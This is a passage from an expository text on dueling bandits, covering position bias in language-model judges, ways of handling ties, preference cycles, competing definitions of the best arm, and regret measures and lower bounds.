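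Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so asking it the same question again in the same order would not have revealed the problem.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured position bias by swapping the answers in 439 pairs and counting how many verdicts changed. They subtracted the share that changes anyway when a judge is given the same prompt twice. After this correction, swapping changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for two judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five language models from 2026. Typed decision models, a cheaper type of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, were more biased than the 2026 language models. All eight that they tested had a position bias, with up to 24 changed verdicts per 100, despite an instruction in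 the prompt to ignore the order.

A model with low bias on one task may not have low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when the same model compared text summaries, its verdict depended on their order for 908 pairs. It chose the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and the summary shown first in both orders for one.

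Asking in both orders and averaging the two answers removes position bias, because each option appears once in each position. For the typed decision models, Lukassen and colleagues found that this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

The gain is often small because many of the verdicts that flip were close to guesses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compares four judges' verdicts with reference answers. Verdicts that stayed the same when the order was swapped agreed with the reference on 60–69% of pairs, compared with only 47–51% for verdicts that flipped. Averaging turns a flip into a tie, which fairly reflects the judge's low accuracy on these pairs. Other biases remain, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of judges that grade with a rubric, notes that removing position bias does not necessarily bring them closer to human ratings.

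A learner that asks in both orders should record the two answers as one duel with a result of 1, ½ or 0. Both answers concern the same item, so counting them as two independent duels would make the confidence interval too narrow. If the learner can ask only once per item, choosing the order at random still makes the two win probabilities sum to one.

### Filling several places with copies of two arms

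Some systems display m items at a time, where m is greater than two, and record only which one the user chose. A learner can still run a dueling bandit algorithm on such a system by filling the m places with copies of two arms. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, work out how this changes the preferences, assuming that the winner is distributed as if the system picked two of the m places at random and held a duel between them.

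With two copies of i and two of j, there are six possible pairs of places. One contains only copies of i, one contains only copies of j, and four contain one of each. A copy of i therefore wins with probability 1/6 + (4/6)·p(i,j). In general, the probability is α + β·p(i,j), where α = (1 − β)/2 and

- β = m/(2(m − 1)) if m is even
- β = (m + 1)/(2m) if m is odd, with a coin toss to decide which arm gets the extra copy.

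Since 2α + β = 1, the new probabilities still sum to one. Every gap shrinks to β times its original size, so the Condorcet winner stays the same. With four places, β is 2/3 and the learner needs about 2.25 times as many duels. Because β never falls below 1/2, the increase is at most fourfold.

Unlike an unknown position bonus, β is known in advance, so a learner can recover the original probabilities if it needs them. It subtracts α from each result and divides by β. With four places, this turns a win into 1.25 and a loss into −0.25. The corrected results have the right average but vary more, so the correction does not reduce the number of duels needed.

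### Ties

A mixed result list often attracts no clicks, or the same number for both rankers, and a human judge may see no difference between two answers, so the learner needs a rule for ties. Suppose i wins 30% of its duels with j, loses 20% and ties the other 50%. Suppose also that i wins 57% of its duels with k, with no ties.

| Rule | p(i,j) | p(j,i) | p(i,k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is half a win for each arm | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
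| Discard ties | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| A tie is a win for neither arm | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

If a tie counts as a win for neither arm, the two win probabilities sum to less than one. This can also hide the Condorcet winner, because arm i may win more of its duels with arm j than it loses and still have a win probability of 1/2 or less.

Half-wins keep complementarity and use every duel. Tossing a coin for each tie gives the same probabilities but adds noise.

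Discarding ties also keeps the two win probabilities summing to one, but it divides each gap by the share of duels that had a winner. The gap between i and j doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 because half of their duels are ties. No gap changes sign, so the Condorcet winner is the same under both rules, but the relative sizes of the gaps can change. Here, i's gap over j is smaller than its gap over k when ties count as half-wins, but larger when ties are discarded. The choice of rule can therefore affect regret, the transitivity conditions and any definition of "best" that uses average win rates, such as the Borda winner.

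A true tie, where p(i,j) is exactly 1/2, causes a different problem. Many guarantees for dueling bandits contain the term 1/Δ², which grows without limit as the gap Δ approaches zero. A gap of 0.01 takes about 74,000 duels to settle by the standard used above. If the gap is zero, a learner that must settle the pair before stopping never finishes unless it makes a mistake. A tie between two weak arms is harmless if the learner can eliminate both without settling the tie. If the two best arms tie with each other, no Condorcet winner exists.

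### Collecting duels from human judges

Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, had to deal with near-ties, random placement and cost together. They wanted to find the best text passages for answering a search query by asking people to compare two passages at a time. Every judgment of the same pair had to come from a different person. They set three requirements for a suitable algorithm:

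- Near linearity: the number of comparisons should grow roughly in proportion to the number of items. They were willing to assume strong transitivity to achieve this.
- Equality tolerance: the algorithm must cope with gaps close or equal to zero.
- Parsimony: it must need few judgments in total and few of any one pair.

Judges were not allowed to declare a tie, because "nearly equal" has no universal definition. They had to look for a meaningful difference, however small.

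Yan and colleagues found that most published algorithms failed at least one requirement in theory, so they tested the more promising ones in simulations with 100 arms. In Case A, the arms have a total order, and each one beats every lower arm with probability 0.75. In Case B, two arms tie with each other and beat each of the other 98 with probability 0.75, and those 98 tie with one another.

The simulations compared four algorithms. Double Thompson Sampling draws plausible win probabilities at random, given the results so far, and uses them to pick a likely winner and an opponent. MergeDTS does something similar within small batches of arms, but pairs the likely winner with its weakest rival to eliminate arms quickly. Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits pairs arms at random and eliminates those with low estimated strength. The fourth method, published by Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker in 2021,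 compares each arm with at least seven random others and drops those that win half of their comparisons or fewer. It repeats this until at most nine arms remain, then compares every remaining pair. Yan and colleagues also tried a version of this method that judges the final pairs a second time.

Each method had 1,000 runs per case and at most 1,000 comparisons per run. The last column gives the number of judgments for the most frequently compared pair in a run of Case A.

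| Algorithm | Case A: best arm found | Case B: at least one winner found | Comparisons in Case A | Most judgments of one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson Sampling | 12.4% | 71.7% | 1,000 | 4–24 |
| MergeDTS | 10.8% | 63.9% | 1,000 | 31–93 |
| Round-Efficient Dueling Bandits | 14.1% | 76.9% | 1,000 | 2–5 |
| Clarke and colleagues | 50.2% | 76.0% | 599–759 | 2–5 |
| The same, with an extra final round | 51.0% | 81.4% | 624–781 | 3–6 |

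The standard for "found" is generous because a run could return several items. In Case A, Clarke and colleagues' method returned two or more tied items in 497 of its 1,000 runs.

Case A was harder than Case B, though Yan and colleagues had expected it to be easier. Average win rates explain why. In Case A, the best arm wins 75% of duels against random opponents and the second-best wins 74.5%, so only direct duels between the two help much to distinguish them. In Case B, each of the two winners wins about 75% of such duels, and every other arm wins slightly less than 50%.

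At a gap of 0.25, identifying the better option in one pair with 95% confidence takes about 120 duels, so 1,000 duels would be enough for about eight of the 4,950 pairs. Algorithms that wait for statistical confidence have little chance to act on it in so short a run, so the results do not show that the other three algorithms are poor in general.

Yan and colleagues then used the method of Clarke and colleagues, with the extra final round, on 50 queries from the 2021 Deep Learning Track of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Each query had between 5 and 130 passages, with a median of 15. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the two passages side by side, with a randomly chosen one on the left. Each task contained ten real pairs and three test pairs in which one passage was off-topic. The researchers excluded the data of anyone who got fewer than 75% of the test pairs right. They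 obtained 10,697 usable judgments for $3,830, or just under 36 cents each.

The collection also provided an unplanned test of how well the method tolerates equally good passages. After the experiment, the researchers discovered that 460 of the 1,570 passages had an exact duplicate in the same pool. A good method should rank identical texts close together. For the ten queries where the top passage had duplicates and the method had eliminated some passages before the final round, 9 of the 12 duplicates reached the top five, and the other three were eliminated earlier.

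The two final rounds compared the same passages but shared at least one top passage for only 22 of the 50 queries. Combining the rounds reduced the number of passages in first place from 75 to 66, so some queries still had no single winner.

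## Deciding which option counts as the best

A preference matrix lists the probability that each arm beats each other arm, but it doesn't give each arm a single score. Whoever sets up a dueling bandit therefore has to choose a rule for deciding which arm is best, and sensible rules can give different answers for the same matrix.

### The Condorcet winner

The usual rule comes from the theory of elections and bears the name of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Arm i is the Condorcet winner if

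p(i,j) > 1/2 for every other arm j.

Complementarity ensures that there is never more than one.

A weaker definition requires only p(i,j) ≥ 1/2, so several arms can satisfy it if they tie with one another. The two top arms in Yan and colleagues' Case B do so, though neither is a Condorcet winner in the strict sense.

The definition of a Condorcet winner restricts only the pairs that include the winner. With ten arms, that is 9 of the 45 pairs. The losing arms may therefore form a cycle among themselves, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

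In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) argue that when a Condorcet winner exists, there is good reason to insist on it, because users prefer it to every alternative. But some preference matrices have no Condorcet winner.

### How a winner can fail to exist

Suppose the users of a system belong to three equal groups, each with its own ranking of arms A, B and C.

| Group | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
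|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, with 2/3 | B, with 2/3 | C, with 2/3 |

If a third of users rank three arms A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then no arm beats both of the others, even though every user has a consistent ranking. When each duel goes to a random user, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The cycle remains with unequal groups as long as each has fewer than half of the users. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. Condorcet later formalised it as the voting paradox.

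Cycles can also arise even when users agree. Take three dice with each number on two faces: 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A search ranker whose quality varies from query to query is a little like one of these dice.

If an independent coin flip decided which arm was better in each pair, K arms would have a Condorcet winner with probability K/2^(K−1). That is 75% for three arms, 31% for five and 2% for ten. Real preferences are much more orderly than coin flips, so finding out how often a winner exists requires data.

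### The test with 136 search rankers

Zoghi and colleagues ran such a test on 136 rankers from a Microsoft web search research dataset, in which human experts had labelled how relevant each document was to particular queries. Each ranker orders documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. For every pair of rankers, the researchers simulated 400,000 interleaved comparisons, using a click model to generate clicks from the expert labels. With that many comparisons, the standard error of each win probability is about 0.0008, so chance could reverse the winner only in the closest pairs.

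They then drew 10,000 random sets of K rankers for each K from 1 to 136 and counted the sets with a Condorcet winner. Two rankers always have one unless they tie, but the share fell rapidly as K grew, and the full set of 136 had none. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, report the same rapid fall, but they used the same rankers and the same type of click model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

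Whether a Condorcet winner exists evidently depends on the users as well as the arms. In these tests, the simulated users followed an "informational" model, which represents people who want to learn about several sides of a topic and tend to keep reading after finding a highly relevant document. With the same rankers and documents but two other standard models, one for users who examine every result and one for users looking for a specific page, the full set of 136 rankers did have a Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues suggest that informational users are more likely to produce cycles like those of the dice because they see more of each list, but they did not test this explanation.

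An algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner can fail badly when there isn't one. Zoghi and colleagues selected five of the rankers with no Condorcet winner among them and ran one such algorithm, Relative Upper Confidence Bound, on simulated duels. Its regret grew in proportion to the number of duels, so it never settled on a good choice. A learner can use duels to test whether a Condorcet winner exists, but the test requires extra duels.

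### Cycles in preferences over language-model answers

When people or models compare answers from language models, the arms may be the answers to one prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They then suppose that each labeler ranks n answers at random, with all rankings equally likely. As n grows, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly like 1/√n with three labelers and like 1/n with any even number of labelers, while the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. They extend these results to some models in which the rankings are not equally likely.

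Labelers who rank at random share no view of what makes an answer good. Answers that clearly differ in quality should produce far fewer cycles, so these rates may be much too pessimistic for real sets of answers.

Measurements of intransitivity so far come mostly from language models acting as judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines cycles in a model's preferences among three other models' answers to the same instruction. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of only 0.020 for one set of GPT-4o labels. GPT-4o was less intransitive than a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B. Having judges reason step by step improved their accuracy but made their pairwise rankings more intransitive. The paper also notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, which makes it hard to tell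 whether a judge's cycles are errors or reflect real human tastes.

Twenty answers form 1,140 triplets, so even if only 2% of triplets are cyclic, there are about 23 cycles. These don't affect the Condorcet winner if they only involve answers that it beats.

Chawla and colleagues found widespread inconsistency when models expressed their own preferences instead of judging answers. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items, for example by choosing which of two jokes was funnier or which of two people a runaway car should hit. gpt-oss-20b chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Even when the prompt wording and presentation order were fixed, every model violated strong transitivity on every task by more than noise around a single set of scores could explain.

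A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, so one model can behave like the three groups of users above. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fitted mixture for Gemma 4 31B contained only one ranking on three of the four tasks. Choices can also violate strong transitivity and still have a Condorcet winner, as happened with the arXiv rankers.

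### Three definitions that always give an answer

- The Copeland winner is the arm that beats the largest number of other arms. Several arms can share the title.
- The Borda winner is the arm with the highest average win probability against the other arms, which is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival.
- The von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities w(1), ..., w(K) for choosing among the arms. For every arm j, they must satisfy Σ w(i)·p(i,j) ≥ 1/2, where the sum runs over all arms i. A player who draws an arm at random with these probabilities has at least an even chance against any fixed opponent.

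The Copeland and Borda winners exist because a finite list of scores always has a maximum. To show that a von Neumann winner also exists, Dudík and colleagues treat the preference matrix as a game. Two players each choose an arm in secret, and the player whose arm wins the duel wins the game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a best way of randomising, which secures a minimum chance of winning whatever the opponent does. Both players have the same arms and face the same matrix, so neither has an advantage and each can secure a chance of exactly 1/2.

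The table applies all four definitions to three small matrices.

| Win probabilities | Condorcet | Copeland | Borda | von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B and C with 0.51, B beats C with 0.99 | A | A | B | A, always |
| A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 2/3 | none | three-way tie | three-way tie | 1/3 each |
| A beats B with 0.90, B beats C with 0.60, C beats A with 0.60 | none | three-way tie | A | C with 2/3, A and B with 1/6 each |

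In the first matrix, B has a Borda score of (0.49 + 0.99)/2 = 0.74, while A scores only 0.51. B scores higher because of its large margin over C. If C were removed, A would be the Borda winner, so which of A and B counts as best depends on the presence of a weak arm that nobody would choose. Strong transitivity rules out this kind of conflict, because it would require A to beat C with probability at least 0.99. Even without strong transitivity, a Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above 1/2, the average over all arms.

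The third matrix is an uneven cycle. In a three-arm cycle, each arm's von Neumann probability is proportional to the gap between the other two arms. The gap between A and B is 0.4 and the other two gaps are 0.1, so C's probability is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. C wins only narrowly, but it beats A, the arm with the largest winning margin. If the mixture used A more often, an opponent could gain by always playing C.

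Liu and colleagues study the same solution in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains two language models to each produce the answer that people would prefer. They prove that the solution mixes several answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. Without ties, any such mixture contains at least three answers, because one of any two answers beats the other.

### How often the definitions disagree

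On the six arXiv rankers, all the definitions choose ranker 1, whose Borda score of 0.572 is ahead of ranker 2's 0.546.

The definitions agreed less often on the random subsets of the 136 rankers. Zoghi and colleagues counted how often different definitions had at least one winning arm in common. They included a fourth alternative, the random-walk winner, which is the arm that a random walk visits most often if it tends to move from each arm towards the arms that beat it. For the von Neumann winner, they counted every arm with a positive probability, which makes an overlap more likely.

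| | von Neumann | Borda | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 99.94% | 51.49% | 56.15% |
| von Neumann | | 77.66% | 82.11% |
| Borda | | | 94.81% |

In almost half of the matrices, no arm was both a Copeland winner and a Borda winner, so the choice between these definitions often changes which arm counts as best.

Copeland and von Neumann winners nearly always overlap in these data, but they don't have to. Dudík and colleagues constructed a five-arm example with no overlap, shown here as win probabilities.

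| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| Arm 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Arm 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Arm 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Arm 5 | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Arm 4 beats three other arms, more than any other arm does, and is the Copeland, Borda and random-walk winner. But it loses to arm 1 with probability 0.75, and it is not part of the von Neumann winner, which is an even mixture of arms 1, 2 and 3. This mixture ties with each of them and beats arm 4 with probability 0.517 and arm 5 with probability 0.508.

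### Copies of an arm

Dudík and colleagues object to the Copeland and Borda winners because adding an exact copy of an arm can change them. In the cycle of 2/3 majorities, A, B and C are equally good by either definition. If a copy of A is added, C beats both A and its copy, so C has two wins and every other arm has one. C's Borda score rises from 0.50 to 0.56, while B's falls to 0.44. C becomes the only winner under both definitions, even though users have no new option.

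When a copy of A is added, the von Neumann winner still assigns probability 1/3 to each of B and C, and A and its copy share the remaining third in any proportion.

This matters in practice because a large collection of ranking policies may contain many identical ones. Duplicates also occur by accident, as in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Copies cause a milder problem for Condorcet's definition. An exact copy of the winner ties with it, so neither is a strict Condorcet winner, but both satisfy the weaker version.

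### Small margins and the cost of learning

The Copeland score ignores the size of a win, so a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99. If a probability is close to 1/2, a tiny change can reverse the result and change the winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that the number of duels needed to find the correct Copeland ranking can therefore become arbitrarily large. One remedy is to choose a tolerance ε and treat every gap smaller than ε as undecided. Each arm then has a range of possible scores, from its number of clear wins to that number plus all its undecided pairings.

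A small error in one entry has little effect on the Borda score, which averages over K − 1 entries. The Borda score is also easy to estimate. If a learner pairs arm i with random opponents, i's chance of winning each duel is its Borda score, so the learner can treat wins as rewards and run an ordinary bandit algorithm. This convenience has made the Borda winner a common target when preferences change over time.

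However, the top two arms can have very close Borda scores (average win rates) even if one clearly beats the other. In Yan and colleagues' Case A, the scores differ by only half a percentage point, so separating the arms by Borda score takes thousands of times more duels than comparing them directly.

Finding a Copeland winner can take more duels than finding a Condorcet winner known to exist. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016) illustrate this in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* with an example in which arm 1 beats arms 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6, and those three form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9. If a Condorcet winner is known to exist, the algorithm only has to show that arms 2, 3 and 4 each lose to another arm. It can do this with duels inside the cycle, which need roughly a sixteenth as many repetitions as duels with arm 1. Without that information,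 it must also show that arm 1 loses to fewer arms than the others do, which requires many duels with arm 1.

Early algorithms for finding Copeland winners compared every pair thoroughly, and their regret grew as K² log T. Zoghi and colleagues reduced this to K² + K log T with one algorithm and K log K · log T with another, when there are few Copeland winners and each loses to few arms. The first algorithm works better with few arms and the second with many.

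For the von Neumann winner, Dudík and colleagues run two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy chooses one arm for each duel and receives a reward if its arm wins. They prove that regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses the preferences. This bound grows much faster than the log T regret possible when a fixed preference matrix has a Condorcet winner.

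The von Neumann winner is also a set of probabilities over arms instead of a single arm, so it doesn't help an engineer who must permanently install one ranker. A search engine can use it if it can choose a ranker at random for each query. The mixtures tend to be small. Among more than a million matrices drawn from the 136 rankers, none had a von Neumann winner with more than five arms, and the vast majority had one or three.

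Zoghi and colleagues find it hard to argue that any one definition is better than all the others. The Borda winner makes sense if the chosen arm will face typical rivals. The Condorcet winner is the safest choice if critics can pick any one alternative and ask why users did not get it instead. If there is no Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner is the safest choice in that situation.

### When one matrix hides different users

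All of these definitions use a single preference matrix, which can hide disagreement between users. If three of five users always choose A over B and the other two always choose B, then A is the best arm by every definition above, including the von Neumann winner. A system that follows any of these rules will always show A, even to the two users who prefer B.

In *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026) propose keeping a separate matrix for each user when a single decision affects everyone, such as the choice of background music in a shared workplace. They assume each user has a personal Condorcet winner, and define an arm's score for that user as twice its probability of beating this favourite. The favourite scores 1 because it ties with itself, and an arm that always loses to it scores 0.

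The learner then chooses how often to show each arm to maximise the product of the users' average scores, a measure called Nash social welfare. If any user's average is zero, the product is zero, so the learner cannot ignore any user. In the example, showing A in a share x of the rounds gives a product of x³(1 − x)², which is largest at x = 0.6, so the learner would show A 60% of the time and B 40%. Maximising the sum of the scores would mean always showing A.

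This fairness makes learning slower. To find out how well an arm scores for one user, the learner has to duel it against that user's favourite, which may be worthless to everyone else. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that, in the worst case, regret grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), so a run a thousand times longer has about a hundred times the regret. They also give two algorithms that match this growth up to logarithmic factors.

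In simulations with ten users and ten arms, the first of these algorithms gave the worst-off user about 50% more welfare than algorithms that maximised the sum, while average welfare was only about 3% lower. Choosing a random user each round and playing that user's favourite gave the worst-off user slightly more welfare than that, but reduced average welfare by about 12%. Ahmed and Ghasemi also tested their algorithms on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, grouping the rankings into five or ten clusters and treating each cluster as a user. Their algorithms again had the lowest regret, though regret in these tests measures the objective they were designed to maximise.

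The method needs an answer from every user in every round, which might be feasible in a workplace but not for a search engine. It also scores each arm only on how it does against each user's favourite. If every user always picks their favourite over the arm they all rank second, that arm scores zero with every user, the same as an arm they all rank last.

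## Measuring loss and the least loss possible

If the Condorcet winner is the target, its row of the gap matrix determines what every duel costs. Call the winner arm 1. When a round shows arms i and j, the loss depends on Δ(1,i) and Δ(1,j), the winner's gaps over the two arms. There are four common ways to turn these numbers into a loss:

- Strong regret adds the average, (Δ(1,i) + Δ(1,j))/2.
- Weak regret adds the smaller of the two gaps.
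- Binary strong regret adds 1 unless both arms are the winner.
- Binary weak regret adds 1 unless at least one of them is.

The table applies them to four duels between the arXiv rankers, where ranker 1 beats ranker 4 by 0.04 and ranker 5 by 0.11.

| Duel | Strong | Weak | Binary strong | Binary weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 against 4 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 against 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
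| 4 against 5 | 0.075 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

Papers define strong regret differently. Yue and colleagues, who introduced strong and weak regret, add the two gaps instead of averaging them, which doubles every figure for strong regret. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat the average as the standard regret and use "strong" for the larger of the two gaps, which would be 0.11 in the last row. All figures for strong regret here use the average.

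Yue and colleagues interpret regret in terms of the fraction of users who prefer the winner to the arm shown. Strictly, the gap is that fraction minus one half, so it is 0.1 when 60% of users prefer the winner.

The binary versions come from *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017). Wang and Ding also use them in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026), and point out that they are zero for exactly the same duels as the gap-based versions. The totals can still differ widely. On the arXiv matrix, a binary weak regret of 1,000 can correspond to a gap-based weak regret between 40 and 110, depending on which rankers the learner showed.

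### Which loss fits which application

Strong regret suits interleaved search. The user sees results from both rankers, so Chen and Frazier argue that the user is best served when the best ranker supplies every result. For weak regret, they give the example of a food delivery app that recommends restaurants. A customer who sees their favourite restaurant loses nothing if the app also shows another one.

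The binary version of weak regret treats every option except the favourite as equally bad. If the second-best restaurant is nearly as good as the favourite, the version based on gaps is more realistic, because it counts a narrow miss as a very small loss.

Counting duels suits comparisons that all have the same price, such as those by paid judges, and the count also gives an upper limit on regret. No gap exceeds 1/2, so a learner that finds the winner in 1,000 duels and then commits to it has a strong regret of at most 500. But low regret doesn't limit the number of duels needed to find the winner. A learner can have no weak regret for thousands of rounds, because one of its two arms is the winner, and still not have identified which one.

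### The only free duel teaches nothing

In an ordinary bandit, playing the best arm adds no regret and provides another measurement of that arm. Under strong regret, the only duel that adds no regret is the winner against itself, which provides no information about how the arms compare. Every informative duel therefore adds regret, and a learner that commits to dueling the wrong arm with itself will never discover the mistake.

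This is why strong regret grows with the horizon. Suppose a learner on the arXiv matrix explores briefly, names a winner with a 5% chance of error, and uses that ranker for the rest of a million rounds. A wrong choice loses at least 0.04 per round, so mistakes add about 2,000 or more to the expected regret. Reducing the chance of error to one in a million lowers that amount to at most 0.11 and, under Hoeffding's inequality, requires only about four times as many duels. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe setting the chance of error, δ, to 1/T as the usual choice for algorithms that explore first and then commit, though it requires knowing the horizon T in advance.

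Under weak regret, a learner can keep comparing the winner with other arms without adding any loss. Chen and Frazier used this to design the first algorithm whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

The learner still incurs regret while finding the winner. In 2024, Saad, Carpentier and colleagues proved the first lower bound for weak regret in *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits*. They considered matrices in which the winner beats every other arm by the same gap Δ and no gap between two losing arms is larger than Δ. For any algorithm, at least one such matrix leads to weak regret on the order of K/Δ if the run is long enough. This is the order one would expect if each of the K arms needs about 1/Δ² duels and each duel without the winner adds Δ to the regret.

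### Why a tournament can have very high regret

The tournament by Feige and colleagues arranges the elements in a binary tree. A parent and its two children compete until one clearly wins and takes the parent's place. The method prunes the lower levels as it goes, and the best element eventually reaches the root. If every duel counts equally, it does not matter whether a close contest takes place near the root or among the weakest elements.

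It matters a great deal for regret. Suppose the three poor arms in the counterexample by Yue and colleagues, again with gaps of 0.01 among them, each lose to the best arm 99% of the time. Suppose also that there is a good arm that loses to the best one by only 0.01. The table shows the regret from settling different contests with a 5% error allowance and a confidence interval whose half-width is half the gap.

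| Contest | Duels | Strong regret per duel | Total strong regret | Total weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm against the good arm | 74,000 | 0.005 | 370 | 0 |
| One poor arm against another | 74,000 | 0.49 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Best arm against each poor arm in turn | 93 | 0.245 | 23 | 0 |

The first two contests take equally long, so a method that settles both uses twice as many duels as one that settles only the first, but its strong regret is about a hundred times as high. If the gaps among the poor arms shrank to 0.001, the regret from the second contest would grow another hundredfold, while 93 duels against the best arm could still rule out all three poor arms. The tournament's regret can therefore exceed the necessary amount by any factor.

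To keep regret low, a learner must discard poor arms without finding out which of them is the least bad. The best arm to test them against is unknown at the start, and a major difference between dueling bandit algorithms is how they choose opponents.

### The first lower bound

Yue and colleagues proved in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee strong regret that grows more slowly than (K/ε)·log T, where ε is the winner's smallest gap. All logarithms here are natural.

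The proof imagines K possible worlds. In each one, every better arm beats every worse arm by the same gap ε. World 1 ranks the arms 1, 2, ..., K. World j moves arm j to the top and leaves the others in order. The argument then compares world 1 with world j:

1. The two worlds differ only in the duels between arm j and the arms that rank above it in world 1. Arm j wins these duels with probability 1/2 − ε in world 1 and 1/2 + ε in world j. No other duel helps to distinguish the worlds.
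2. In world j, a good learner must spend nearly all its rounds dueling arm j with itself. If it mistakes world j for world 1, it loses on the order of εT.
3. To keep the expected loss small, the learner must make the probability of this mistake very small, roughly 1/T. It therefore needs enough evidence to make one world about T times as likely as the other, which is log T on a logarithmic scale.
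4. An informative duel supplies evidence on the order of ε². In world 1, arm j must therefore take part in on the order of (log T)/ε² duels before the learner can safely ignore it.
5. Arm j's share of the strong regret is ε/2 per duel. Multiplying this by the number of duels gives a cost on the order of (log T)/ε for each of the K − 1 losing arms.

Halving ε halves the loss from each duel but quadruples the number of duels, so the total doubles.

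This is a worst-case result, based on matrices in which all the gaps are equal. With unequal gaps, the least possible regret can be far lower.

### Ruling out each losing arm at the cheapest price

Komiyama and colleagues found the exact cost for any given matrix with a Condorcet winner. Their theorem covers algorithms whose expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every such matrix. This condition excludes a program that always duels arm 1 with itself, which would have no regret if arm 1 happened to be the best. For the algorithms it covers, expected strong regret is eventually at least about C·log T, where

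C = Σ(i ≠ 1) min(j ∈ O(i)) [ (Δ(1,i) + Δ(1,j)) / (2·d(p(i,j), 1/2)) ].

- The sum runs over every losing arm i.
- O(i) is the set of arms that beat i with probability above 1/2. It always contains arm 1.
- (Δ(1,i) + Δ(1,j))/2 is the strong regret of one duel between i and j.
- d(p, 1/2) = p·log(2p) + (1 − p)·log(2(1 − p)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures the average evidence that one duel provides against the two arms being evenly matched. For a small gap Δ, it is close to 2Δ².

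The formula follows from the learner's need to rule out that arm i is the Condorcet winner, which it would be if each of its losing entries were really just above 1/2. Evidence against any of these entries helps rule this out, and the learner needs a total of log T. If all of it comes from duels with arm j, the learner needs log T/d(p(i,j), 1/2) duels. The minimum in the formula corresponds to the opponent that provides the evidence with the least loss.

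The opponent that rules out arm i with the least regret may not be the strongest opponent, the arm that beats i by the largest margin. On the arXiv matrix, ranker 4's strongest opponent is ranker 2, which beats it by 0.05. Ruling out ranker 4 takes about 200·log T duels with ranker 2 or 312·log T duels with ranker 1, so ranker 2 would be the better opponent if every duel had the same regret. But each duel with ranker 2 has a strong regret of 0.045, compared with 0.02 for ranker 1, which brings the total to 9.0·log T with ranker 2 and 6.2·log T with ranker 1. Komiyama and colleagues report that ranker 1 is the opponent with the least total regret for all five of the others. Adding up the five coefficients of log T gives C ≈ 20.7.

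### The four-arm cycle

The four-arm example by Komiyama and colleagues, in which the three losing arms form a cycle, shows how much the choice of opponent can matter.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Arm 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Arm 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The learner can rule out each of arms 2, 3 and 4 in one of two ways: with duels against arm 1, or with duels against the arm that beats it in the cycle. The evidence per duel is

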